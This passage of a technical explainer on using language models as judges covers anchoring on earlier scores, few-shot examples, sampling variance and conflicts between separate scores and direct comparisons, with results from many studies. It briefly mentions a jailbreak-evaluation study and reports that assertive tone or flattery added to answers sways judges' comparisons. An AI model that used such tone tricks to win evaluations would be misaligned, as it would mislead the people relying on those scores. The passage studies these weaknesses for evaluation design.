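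The drop averaged 0.05 points for code review and between 0.28 and 0.34 for the other tasks. Having something to check the answer against doesn't seem to explain this difference, because factual questions had the largest drop. Many of the answers scored near the top of the scale, where there is more room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, which was still 0.23 points where the average without a prior score was between 3.0 and 4.5.

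Every prior score was failing, so the drop has two possible causes. The judge might move its score toward the prior score, as in the formula, or it might treat any failing score as a sign that the answer has faults. GPT-4.1's scores for one summary fit the formula well. The average fell from 4.25 to 3.82, and each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. With w set to 0.27, the formula predicts an average of 3.77.

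On a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and to 4.36 when it included a prior score. The new score began with a 4 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues interpret this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of a prior score matters but its size hardly does. But they analyzed only the first digit of the new score. If the prior score had a weight of w = 0.27, prior scores of 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 would lower a 5 to 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7, which also begin with a 4. Only the result for a prior score of 1.0, which would lower a 5 to 3.9, is evidence against a simple pull toward the prior score.

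Earlier labels can have the same effect as earlier scores. In another test, GPT-4.1 checked the labels that a smaller model had given to 441 messaging campaigns in a compliance system with three categories. Judged against human labels, 222 of the smaller model's labels were wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it didn't see the old label but only 25 when it did. Describing the task as a revision without giving the label did not reduce the number of corrections.

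For the other 219 campaigns, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these campaigns correctly without the label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies, only with GPT-4.1. One was an instruction to analyse each criterion before scoring, and the other was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

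| Remedy | Drop in the summary's score | Change in accuracy after adding a wrong label (percentage points) | Correct labels that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −7.8 | 10.2% |
| Analysis first | 0.63 | −5.5 | 13.4% |
| Warning | 0.46 | 0.0 | 4.3% |

The warning prevented a loss of accuracy on the campaign labels, but the summary's score still dropped on average. The size of the prior score no longer affected the new one, which suggests that GPT-4.1 can mark a text down for having failed before, regardless of how low the earlier score was. The numerical test covered only one summary, so neither remedy is safe to rely on elsewhere without a new test.

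Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scores sometimes help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy, though the earlier scores in their own experiment were random and so couldn't help. But even when an earlier score is informative, the judge doesn't need to see it. The software can store the score and combine it with the new one afterwards, using a weight the team has chosen. If the judge sees the earlier score, nobody knows how much weight it gets, and agreement between the two scores may be partly copying.

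### Scored examples of other answers

The score on a reference example belongs to a different answer, so it doesn't suggest that the new answer has already failed. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured how much such examples help on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question has four answers, which GPT-5.4 scored separately from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 got a question right only if it scored the best answer higher than each of the other three. To create the example, the software picked another question at random, had GPT-5.4 score one of that question's answers, and put the answer and score in the prompt.

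| Example in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A good answer from the same category | 72.4% |
| A bad answer from the same category | 73.8% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% |

Showing one good and one bad answer also gained one or two percentage points. The baseline's margin of error is 2.1 points, so the ranking of the variants may be due to chance. Lail and Markham infer from the cross-category result that an example gives the judge a general sense of the scale rather than knowledge about a type of task.

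Other improvements gave more accuracy for the money. Scoring a fresh example for each question adds a fifth call to the usual four, though a team could avoid that by reusing stored examples. Adding one sentence about what matters in the category raised accuracy to 74.7% and added only a few words of input. Averaging eight runs reached 81.5% at five times the baseline cost, and adding a bad example to those runs raised accuracy only to 81.7%. Averaging may already have removed the noise that the example would have reduced. Combining the category sentence, a bad example and eight runs of each of two models reached 82.6% at 6.8 times the baseline cost. The category sentence with eight runs of GPT-5.4 alone reached 83.6% at 5.3 times the baseline cost.

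This test would miss much of the harm anchoring could do. All four answers to a question share the same example, so an example that lowered every score by a point would leave their order unchanged. The example's score also came from GPT-5.4 itself, so it could carry over the judge's severity but not correct it.

Such shifts affect pass-or-fail decisions more. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5 to judge replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get harmful instructions out of a model. The judge scored how usable the instructions were from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.25 counted as a successful jailbreak. Wu and colleagues compared a prompt without examples to one with five examples, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A third prompt used the same examples but asked for whole numbers from 1 to 5. In the table,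 F1 is a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Test set | No examples | Five examples, 0 to 1 | Five examples, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with deliberate errors: share wrongly counted as successes | 18.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| Replies with human labels: F1 | 87.4% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Instructions in correct or incorrect order: F1 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 84.9% |

Lower is better in the top row and higher is better in the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences from the prompt without examples were statistically significant. Both were on the replies with human labels, in opposite directions. The study had no 1-to-5 version without examples, so the improvement with the 1-to-5 prompt might come from the scale rather than the examples. Wu and colleagues kept the prompt without examples as their default. Covering the whole scale with examples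 is a sensible precaution against biasing scores toward one end, but it did not reliably improve results in this test.

### Reference answers with less than full marks

Some prompts give the judge a reference answer to the question it is marking. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Li and colleagues, tested whether the score attached to that answer affects the judge's scores, as well as testing the order of the rubric's levels. Li and colleagues had noticed the problem while evaluating a financial advice assistant, when one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

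The two benchmarks already had reference answers worth 5 points. For scores of 1 to 4, one GPT model wrote an answer to match each score's description, and another checked that the answer matched. Five judges then scored the same responses with a reference answer for each score, and without one.

When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give similar scores to the responses they were marking. A reference answer with full marks did not shift the distribution in this way, and it brought the judges' scores closest to people's. With a full-marks reference answer, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on one benchmark and from 0.553 to 0.634 on the other, compared with using no reference answer. The higher figures also use a majority vote over three runs, which may account for a little of the gain. Yamauchi and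 colleagues also found a gain from a reference example with a score of 5.

Adding a full-marks reference answer to the prompt changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and benchmark, more than almost any other prompt change in the study. The prompt with this answer was also the most accurate, so a team that looked only at the stability of its scores would have rejected it.

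A reference answer with full marks may work better because the judge can use it as a key. If a response lacks something in the key, that omission is probably a fault. A 2-point answer makes a poor key because a response that matches it may share its mistakes. However, Li and colleagues always changed the reference text and its score together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two affected the judges' scores.

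### Examples in the prompt or rescaling afterwards

A team with a few human ratings can put the rated items in the prompt or use the ratings to fit a calibration map. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria, including clarity and accuracy. The main judge, Sarvam-M, is a 24-billion-parameter model that specialises in Indian languages. The table shows how well its scores correlated with human ratings.

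| Version of the judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Original model, no examples | 0.106 |
| Original model, up to three examples | 0.184 |
| Trained model, three examples | 0.184 |
| Trained model, no examples | 0.136 |
| Trained model, rescaled with 5 labelled items | 0.044 |
| Trained model, rescaled with 40 labelled items | 0.112 |
| Trained model, rescaled with 160 labelled items | 0.144 |

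With fewer than about 40 labelled items, the 95% interval for the rescaled scores included zero, and rescaling was worse than leaving the scores alone. For Gemma 3, the other judge in this test, rescaling never beat the original scores, even with 160 labels.

The comparison favours examples, though, because it measures correlation, while rescaling mainly corrects severity. Linear rescaling changes the pooled correlation only by moving the criteria relative to each other, or by getting the sign of a slope wrong when it has only a few labels. Züfle and colleagues recommended 32 labels for matching the overall distribution of scores, which is an easier task.

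The examples also widened the spread of the judges' scores. For the best judge from each of three model families, the spread rose on average from 32% of the human spread without examples to 62% with them. A simple pull towards one number would have narrowed it. To avoid such a pull, the software took examples from the different rating levels in turn. It picked up to three for each language and criterion, so a full set needs as many as 36 human ratings, about the number at which rescaling begins to be reliable.

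Examples helped some judges more than others. Gemma 3's correlation rose from 0.124 to 0.166 with examples, while Aya Expanse's rose only from 0.011 to 0.019. Even a correlation of 0.184 is far too low to trust a judge's score for a single answer.

A team can also use both methods if it fits the map to scores the judge gave with the examples already in the prompt. Items used as examples shouldn't also be used to fit the map or check the result. For example, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) sets aside 20% of 97 human-rated stories as possible examples and keeps the rest for checking the judge. To get a varied selection, it groups the stories by their scores on the different criteria and picks representative ones.

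Examples also show the judge how precise to be. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* uses whole numbers in its prompt examples for most scales and two decimals for the scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who changes the scale therefore has to rewrite the examples.

### What the number refers to

In most of these results, the effect of showing the judge a number depended on whether it described the item being judged or another item. Seeing a number meant to describe the item itself, such as an earlier score, lowered the judge's scores and prevented corrections. Numbers for other items helped modestly or not at all, and were clearly harmful mainly when the judge saw a low score on a reference answer to the same question.

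But the studies also used different kinds of scores. The earlier scores were random and always below the pass mark, while the scores on examples came from a person or model that had judged the text, or from the level description the text was written to fit. Kapetanovic and colleagues also point out that they had no matching prompt with an irrelevant number, so they can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the note around it.

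An experiment could take 100 plans with human ratings and put a 2 or a 5 in each prompt as the plan's own earlier score, as the score of another plan shown in full, or as an irrelevant number, such as a room number. Two runs without any added number would measure ordinary variation. If the judge's score moves toward any number in the prompt, w should be similar in all three roles. If the judge responds to what the number refers to, w should be near zero for the room number and clearly positive for the earlier score.

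A judge should respond to an example's score, because the score shows how strictly the manager marks. If she gave a mediocre plan a 5, she is a generous marker, and plan B should get a higher score than a strict marker would give it. A rise in plan B's score could therefore be anchoring or a correct reading of her scale. To tell them apart, the experiment needs one more comparison, in which the example's score stays at 3 and its text changes. A judge that uses the example to learn the scale should score plan B higher when the 3 went to a poor plan than when it went to an excellent one, while a judge that only anchors on the number should give plan B the same score both times.

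Until someone runs this experiment, the clinic should keep earlier scores out of the prompt. It can try adding a few examples that the manager has rated, spread across the scale, and keep them only if they bring the judge's scores closer to her ratings of other plans.

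## Is variation between runs noise or information?

A judge's score can change between runs on the same prompt. The clinic's judge gives plan B a 4 in about 73 runs out of 100 and a 3 in the other 27. One response is to treat the 3s as errors and set the temperature to 0, so plan B gets its most likely score. The other is to treat the mix of scores as a sign of the judge's uncertainty, run the judge several times and average the results.

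The choice can determine whether the plan is approved. Suppose the assistant goes ahead with any plan that scores at least 4. Plan B passes if the judge runs at temperature 0, passes about three times in four if the score comes from a single sampled run, and fails if the score is the average over many runs, which is 3.73.

### Where the variation comes from

The simplest source is the random draw of the score itself, which disappears at temperature 0.

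If the judge explains its score first, sampling also changes the explanation. Suppose half of the judge's explanations mention that staff would have to look for records in two systems, and half don't. After an explanation that mentions it, the judge gives a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. After one that doesn't, it gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The variance of the score then has two parts:

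Var(score) = E[Var(score | explanation)] + Var(E[score | explanation])

The variation after a given explanation is 0.09, and the variation between explanations is 0.25, almost three-quarters of the total. Averaging over the token probabilities from one run removes only the first. A temperature of 0 removes both, but only because the judge follows the same explanation every time, so the manager never learns that another plausible explanation leads to a different score.

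Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness" and argue that one repeatable output can still mislead. They had three small models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. Their reliability measure, McDonald's omega, was a perfect 1 in every test at temperature 0, but ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1. Omega suits numbers better than unordered options like these, so the exact values should be read with some caution. The argument is strongest for judges that reason before they answer, because when a judge writes only a single-token score, the one repeatable output is at least its most likely score.

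The third source is the computation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an extreme example from a forum summary of the problem, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

Camuffo and colleagues attributed the changes they saw at temperature 0 to hardware and arithmetic of this kind. But rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of the additions should differ between two identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the difference mainly to server load. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions and therefore, very slightly, the logits. According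 to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, this happens on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips. Thinking Machines has published code that addresses the problem for teams that run their own models, but it doesn't help those that rely on a provider's service.

Such tiny differences change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally likely. A long explanation has many points where this can happen, and one different word can change the rest of the explanation.

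*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, measured how much a judge's scores vary between runs. GPT-4o mini judged 200 samples per task ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The standard deviation of one sample's score was still 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Switching between three judge models produced two to four times as much variation.

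### What averaging can remove

Suppose the manager would give a plan a 3.0, while the judge's scores for it average 3.8 in the long run and have a standard deviation of 0.6. The judge's bias is 0.8 points. If the software averages k independent runs, the expected squared error is

E[(average − target)²] = bias² + σ²/k

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. The variance shrinks because errors in different runs partly cancel. The bias is the same in every run, so it doesn't cancel.

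| Number of runs | Expected squared error, bias of 0.8 | Expected squared error, bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Nine runs cut the error by about a third with the larger bias and by 80% with the smaller one. With the larger bias, no number of runs can bring the error below 0.64. If the team could use human ratings to remove that bias completely, a single run would have an error of 0.36, lower than any number of uncorrected runs could achieve.

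A temperature of 0 brings σ close to 0, but it also changes the bias, because the judge returns its most likely score instead of its average. For plan B that means 4 instead of 3.73. If the manager would give the plan a 4, temperature 0 makes no error, while averaging over unlimited runs leaves a squared error of 0.07. If she would give it a 3.5, the squared error is 0.25 at temperature 0 and 0.05 with averaging. Neither method is always better, so choosing one for a particular judge requires human ratings.

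### How often judges disagree with themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges, three times each at a temperature of 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, the judges chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie. Agreement between the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for the DeepSeek-trained Qwen and 0.563 for Qwen3, all well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly treat as good agreement. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

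The judges were more consistent when deciding whether a summary contradicted its source article, with alphas of 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788. When they scored news summaries from 1 to 5, consistency depended heavily on the criterion. The DeepSeek model and Qwen3 scored coherence and factual accuracy consistently, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency.

Alpha can be low even when scores change little between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that if 95% of verdicts carry the same label, two raters would match 90.5% of the time by chance. A judge whose runs match 90% of the time would therefore get an alpha slightly below 0. If most of the summaries are fluent and the judge gives nearly all of them the same score, a few small changes can produce a very low alpha. Anyone reporting alpha should also report how many points the scores typically move.

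Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether the variation is worth keeping. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy on summaries that might contradict their articles. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to contradictory and faithful summaries.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
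| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Their conclusion that turning off sampling hurts performance is too strong, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points are no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. The gains from voting are more convincing because they are larger and appear for all three judges. For the DeepSeek model and Qwen3, which reason before they answer, a vote can combine several lines of reasoning, which a single run at temperature 0 can't do. This explanation works less well for Llama. If a judge writes only a label, the majority label from many runs should match the label it gives without sampling. Llama's single runs varied by about 2 points, so its gain of 3 points over the version without sampling may be partly luck.

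### Temperature and written reasoning

Older experiments suggested that the best temperature depends on whether the judge reasons in writing. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 score news summaries at different temperatures and averaged ten runs at each. Agreement with experts fell steadily as the temperature rose when the judge gave no written reasoning, but when it did, agreement rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5, then levelled off or fell.

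They suggest that a higher temperature produces more varied explanations, whose errors partly cancel in the average score. This fits the variance split described above. Near temperature 0, ten runs mostly repeat one explanation, so averaging them adds little. When the judge gives no explanation, there are no different lines of reasoning to combine, and a higher temperature mainly gives more weight to low-probability scores.

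Stureborg and colleagues also compared one GPT-4 run at temperature 0 with the average of ten runs at temperature 1. The table shows the average correlation (Kendall's tau) with experts' scores.

| Scale | One run at temperature 0 | Average of ten runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Averaging helped on the shortest scale, probably because it broke ties, but not on the other two. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of runs, so it can't show whether ten runs at a lower temperature would have done better. Stureborg and colleagues recommended a single run at temperature 0 on a 1-to-10 scale, without written reasoning. That was reasonable advice for GPT-4, but many current judges reason before every answer, so the result with written reasoning is more relevant to them.

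Temperature also hardly affects some kinds of inconsistency, such as the order-dependence that Feng and colleagues measured in pairwise verdicts.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Most studies measure either the repeatability or the accuracy of scores, but Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both, along with severity. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 1,000 points across five competencies. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays from four sets, each with two trained human raters. The provider withdrew access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores, but also controlled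 the record that establishes the date.

The table shows where the variation in the Brazilian scores came from.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Differences in severity between judges | 16.7% |
| Judges' differing views of particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |
| Judges' differing severity on particular topics | 1.0% |

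Differences between judges accounted for about four times as much variance as repeated runs. Dependability here is the share of the variance in a judge's scores that comes from the essays rather than from repetition. Nine judges reached a dependability of at least 0.80 with one run, and the other three reached it with two.

To find out how much of the run-to-run variation came from the temperature, Sunkavalli had the judges score 125 of the essays repeatedly at temperature 0. The variance between repeats fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge. The judges were limited to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason in writing before scoring. Lowering the temperature might have a different effect on judges that write long explanations.

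Temperature hardly affected the judges' severity. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000. The judges differed much more from one another. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient, scored the essays 30 points higher on average than the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

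Those human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no information about the individual raters. The English essays allow a better test of accuracy because the judges' errors can be compared with the typical gap between two trained raters. On one of the four sets, the best judge, Qwen3-32B, had an error of 2.63 points, compared with a gap of 2.74 between the raters. On the other three sets, the best judge's error was 33% to 88% larger than the gap between the raters. This comparison favors the judges, since it uses whichever of the eleven did best on each set.

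The bias formula shows why more runs would not have helped much. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' typical error after three runs was 191 points. The average variance between repeats was 1,877, so the error would have been about 194 points with a single run and about 189 with an unlimited number. Correcting each judge's average with ten human-scored essays reduced the error to 167 points, and with 100 essays to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which neither more runs nor a constant correction removes.

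### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, which left almost no variation for averaging to remove. The correlation with the average rating from nine people was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen.

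Llama was more repeatable than Qwen but less accurate. Its scores were 23.0 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. Llama's standard deviation between runs averaged less than 0.3 points, so more runs could not have corrected this error. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain it either, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other.

The study is narrow, since both judges are old and small and a weak GPT-2 model wrote all the answers. Tiwari also doesn't give the judges' temperature, so their consistency may partly reflect a low setting. Still, the judges clearly repeated the same mistakes in every run.

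### How many runs to pay for

For an average over many items, one run per item is usually the best use of the budget. Suppose a team wants to estimate a system's average score and can afford N calls. If it scores each item k times, it can score N/k items, and the variance of the estimated average is

(k × variance between items + variance between runs) / N

This grows with k, so scoring new items reduces the standard error more than repeating scores does. With variances like those in the essay audit, scoring 300 essays once would give a standard error of about 8 points out of 1,000. Scoring 100 essays three times would take the same number of runs and give a standard error of about 13. Repeats make sense only when the team has run out of items.

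A temperature of 0 makes sense for such runs if the judge writes only a score. It's also enough for a single decision when the score is far from the cut-off and the team mainly needs a reproducible result, as far as the hardware allows. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the software can read the spread of scores from the same run.

Repeated runs are more useful for single decisions near a cut-off, especially when the judge reasons first. The temperature must be above 0 so that the runs can follow different lines of reasoning. Plan B gets a 4 in 73% of runs, so three runs will include both a 3 and a 4 about 59% of the time, five runs about 79% and ten runs about 96%. Three runs that agree are therefore weak evidence that a plan is safely above the cut-off. The assistant could refer the plan to the manager whenever its runs fall on both sides of the cut-off.

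The spread between runs is informative about quality only if it predicts mistakes. The clinic can check this on its labelled plans by comparing the judge's errors on plans whose scores vary with its errors on plans whose scores are stable. If the errors are equally large in both groups, the variation is noise for this purpose. Averaging may still reduce it, but the spread won't help the manager choose which plans to review.

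Repeating a prompt can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as excessive severity or a failure to notice a missing backup. It also can't show how much the score depends on the prompt's wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of the judges by severity changed little in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but considerably in English (0.56).

Repeats made on one day also can't show whether the judge will behave the same way after an update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sunkavalli estimates that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect shifts of 45 points or more at least 86% of the time, while detecting a 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. The clinic could keep a fixed set of old plans and rescore them whenever the provider changes the model.

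## When separate scores and direct comparisons disagree

Suppose the clinic's judge gives plan A a 4 and plan B a 3 when it scores each plan alone, but picks plan B when it compares the two side by side. The assistant can carry out only one plan, so it needs a rule for which verdict to follow.

Some of these conflicts mean very little. If the judge's underlying scores are 3.6 and 3.4, rounding turns a small gap into a whole point. The comparison may also come out differently on another run, or when the plans swap places. If the conflict remains after accounting for rounding, run-to-run variation and plan order, the judge weighs the plans differently in the two formats. Seeing both plans may have revealed an advantage of plan B that the judge had missed, or something irrelevant, such as plan B's more confident wording, may have influenced the judge's choice when the plans were side by side.

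### How often the two formats conflict

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured conflicts between separate scores and direct comparisons on 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different verdicts, the software recorded a tie.

Their conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which the scores and the comparison disagree. It includes outright reversals, like the clinic's, and pairs that tie in one format but have a winner in the other. A judge with a strong position bias therefore gets a high ratio even without reversals, because its comparisons often end in ties while its scores differ.

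The study also looked for contradictions among the comparisons themselves, in groups of four or five answers. A group fails if it contains any three answers A, B and C where B beats A and A beats C but B doesn't beat C, or where A ties with both B and C but B and C don't tie with each other. Larger groups contain more trios, so they fail more often.

The table shows both rates before and after the remedies that the study proposes.

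| Judge | Conflict ratio, before | Conflict ratio, after | Contradictory groups of five, before | Contradictory groups of five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Somewhat newer judges have the same problem. In the Sage test, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of the easy pairs but only 41.5% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose comparisons were the most consistent, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Tied scores may explain much of the drop, since one model wrote all the answers in each hard set.

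### How much of the conflict comes from rounding

Wang and colleagues argue that whole-number scores cause conflicts by discarding information. Two answers can have the same most likely score even though their average scores differ. They prove that such cases exist, but the proof doesn't show how common they are.

The remedy for scores is to ask for a score on a 100-point scale, average over the probabilities, and convert the result back to the original scale. For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging alone lowered the conflict ratio from 23.3% to 17.1%, and the longer scale alone lowered it to 17.9%. Together they brought it to 14.9%. The older G-Eval method reached 15.8%, so most of the gain was already available. (Anyone who implements the new method should take logarithms of the probabilities before applying softmax, as the paper's text implies. The printed formula leaves this step out and would turn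 a certain 5 on a five-point scale into about 3.5.)

The remedy removed about a third of the conflicts for the largest Llama model and about a fifth for the other three judges, so rounding seems to explain only a minority of them. This estimate is rough because averages hardly ever tie, so they conflict with almost every direct comparison that ends in a tie. The study recommends treating averages within a small margin of each other as ties, which reduces this problem.

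For comparisons, the remedy is to add each outcome's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives plan A 0.55, plan B 0.35 and a tie 0.10 when plan A comes first. When plan B comes first, it gives plan A 0.30, plan B 0.60 and a tie 0.10. The two verdicts differ, so the original rule records a tie. The totals are 0.85 for plan A, 0.95 for plan B and 0.20 for a tie, so plan B wins. This works well because most of the contradictions involved ties.

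Another version uses the verdict from whichever order makes the text more predictable to the model. This also breaks ties, but predictability has no obvious connection with quality. For three of the four judges in that test, this version left more contradictions than adding probabilities did.

Accuracy also improved, with GPT-4o's comparisons matching human-checked preferences 81.5% of the time after the change, up from 78.7%. But this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever one answer is better, so even breaking ties at random would have raised it. More consistent verdicts don't show which format is more trustworthy.

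### When a confident tone wins the comparison

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that direct comparisons are easier to distort than separate scores. They tested how judgments change when an answer gains an assertive tone, elaborate wording or flattery, none of which is relevant to the judging criterion.

In one experiment, four open models judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For each pair, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the answer that the judge had liked less, adding one of the three features without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. The judge then evaluated the pair again. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. All three features had similar effects. Larger judges were no less likely to switch. Llama 3.3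 70B switched in 37.8% of its comparisons, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B switched in 32.8%.

A plausible explanation is that a judge comparing two similar answers focuses on their differences, and tone is an easy one to detect. When the judge scores an answer alone, there is no contrast to highlight the tone, so the criterion has more influence on the score.

Ties probably account for part of the gap between 35% and 9%. Suppose plan A scores 5 out of 7 and plan B scores 4, and a more assertive version of plan B also scores 5. The tone raised the score, but only to a tie, which doesn't count as a switch. In a direct comparison, where judges rarely declare ties, the same change in tone could make plan B the winner. When Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of equally good answers, for which a tie is the right result, separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of the pairs and direct comparisons on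 only 2% to 7%. They didn't measure ties on MT-Bench, where they couldn't tell which answers were equally good, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

In another experiment, every prompt had three formatting instructions that a program could check. One answer followed all three, and the other broke at least one. In some versions, the worse answer also had an assertive tone. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but scores remained about as accurate as before. A judge was correct only if it ranked the compliant answer higher, so ties can't explain these results. This is better evidence against comparisons than the 35% figure, because the assertive answer was known to be worse.

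The 35% figure only measures changes from the judge's earlier verdict, and some of the answers it had judged worse may have been better. The study also had no neutral rewrites as a control, so o3-mini might have improved the answers in other ways while rewriting them. In open-ended chat, a clear and confident tone may also be part of what makes an answer good.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether tone could change a leaderboard of six chat models by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. In the ranking based on comparisons, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The ranking based on scores changed less, but it had wrongly placed GPT-4 in the bottom three from the start, alongside LLaMA-13B, a far weaker model.

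### Judging each answer alone before comparing

An earlier study reached a similar conclusion but also found where it doesn't hold. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested 358 ordinary pairs of chat answers and 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The scores were probability-weighted averages, so ties can't have affected the results much. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

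| Judge | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Misleading pairs, critiques then comparison | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Scores were more accurate than comparisons on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. On the misleading pairs, the advantage of scores shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so better judges may be harder to mislead. Tripathi and colleagues found that larger judges switched as often as small ones, which doesn't fit well with this, but the two studies used different models and different ways of misleading them.

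Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons and found that in 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. In one case, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many applications in medicine, finance and elsewhere. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two, it chose the list because it was broader. When it assessed the list alone, it pointed out that the instruction asked for a single example.

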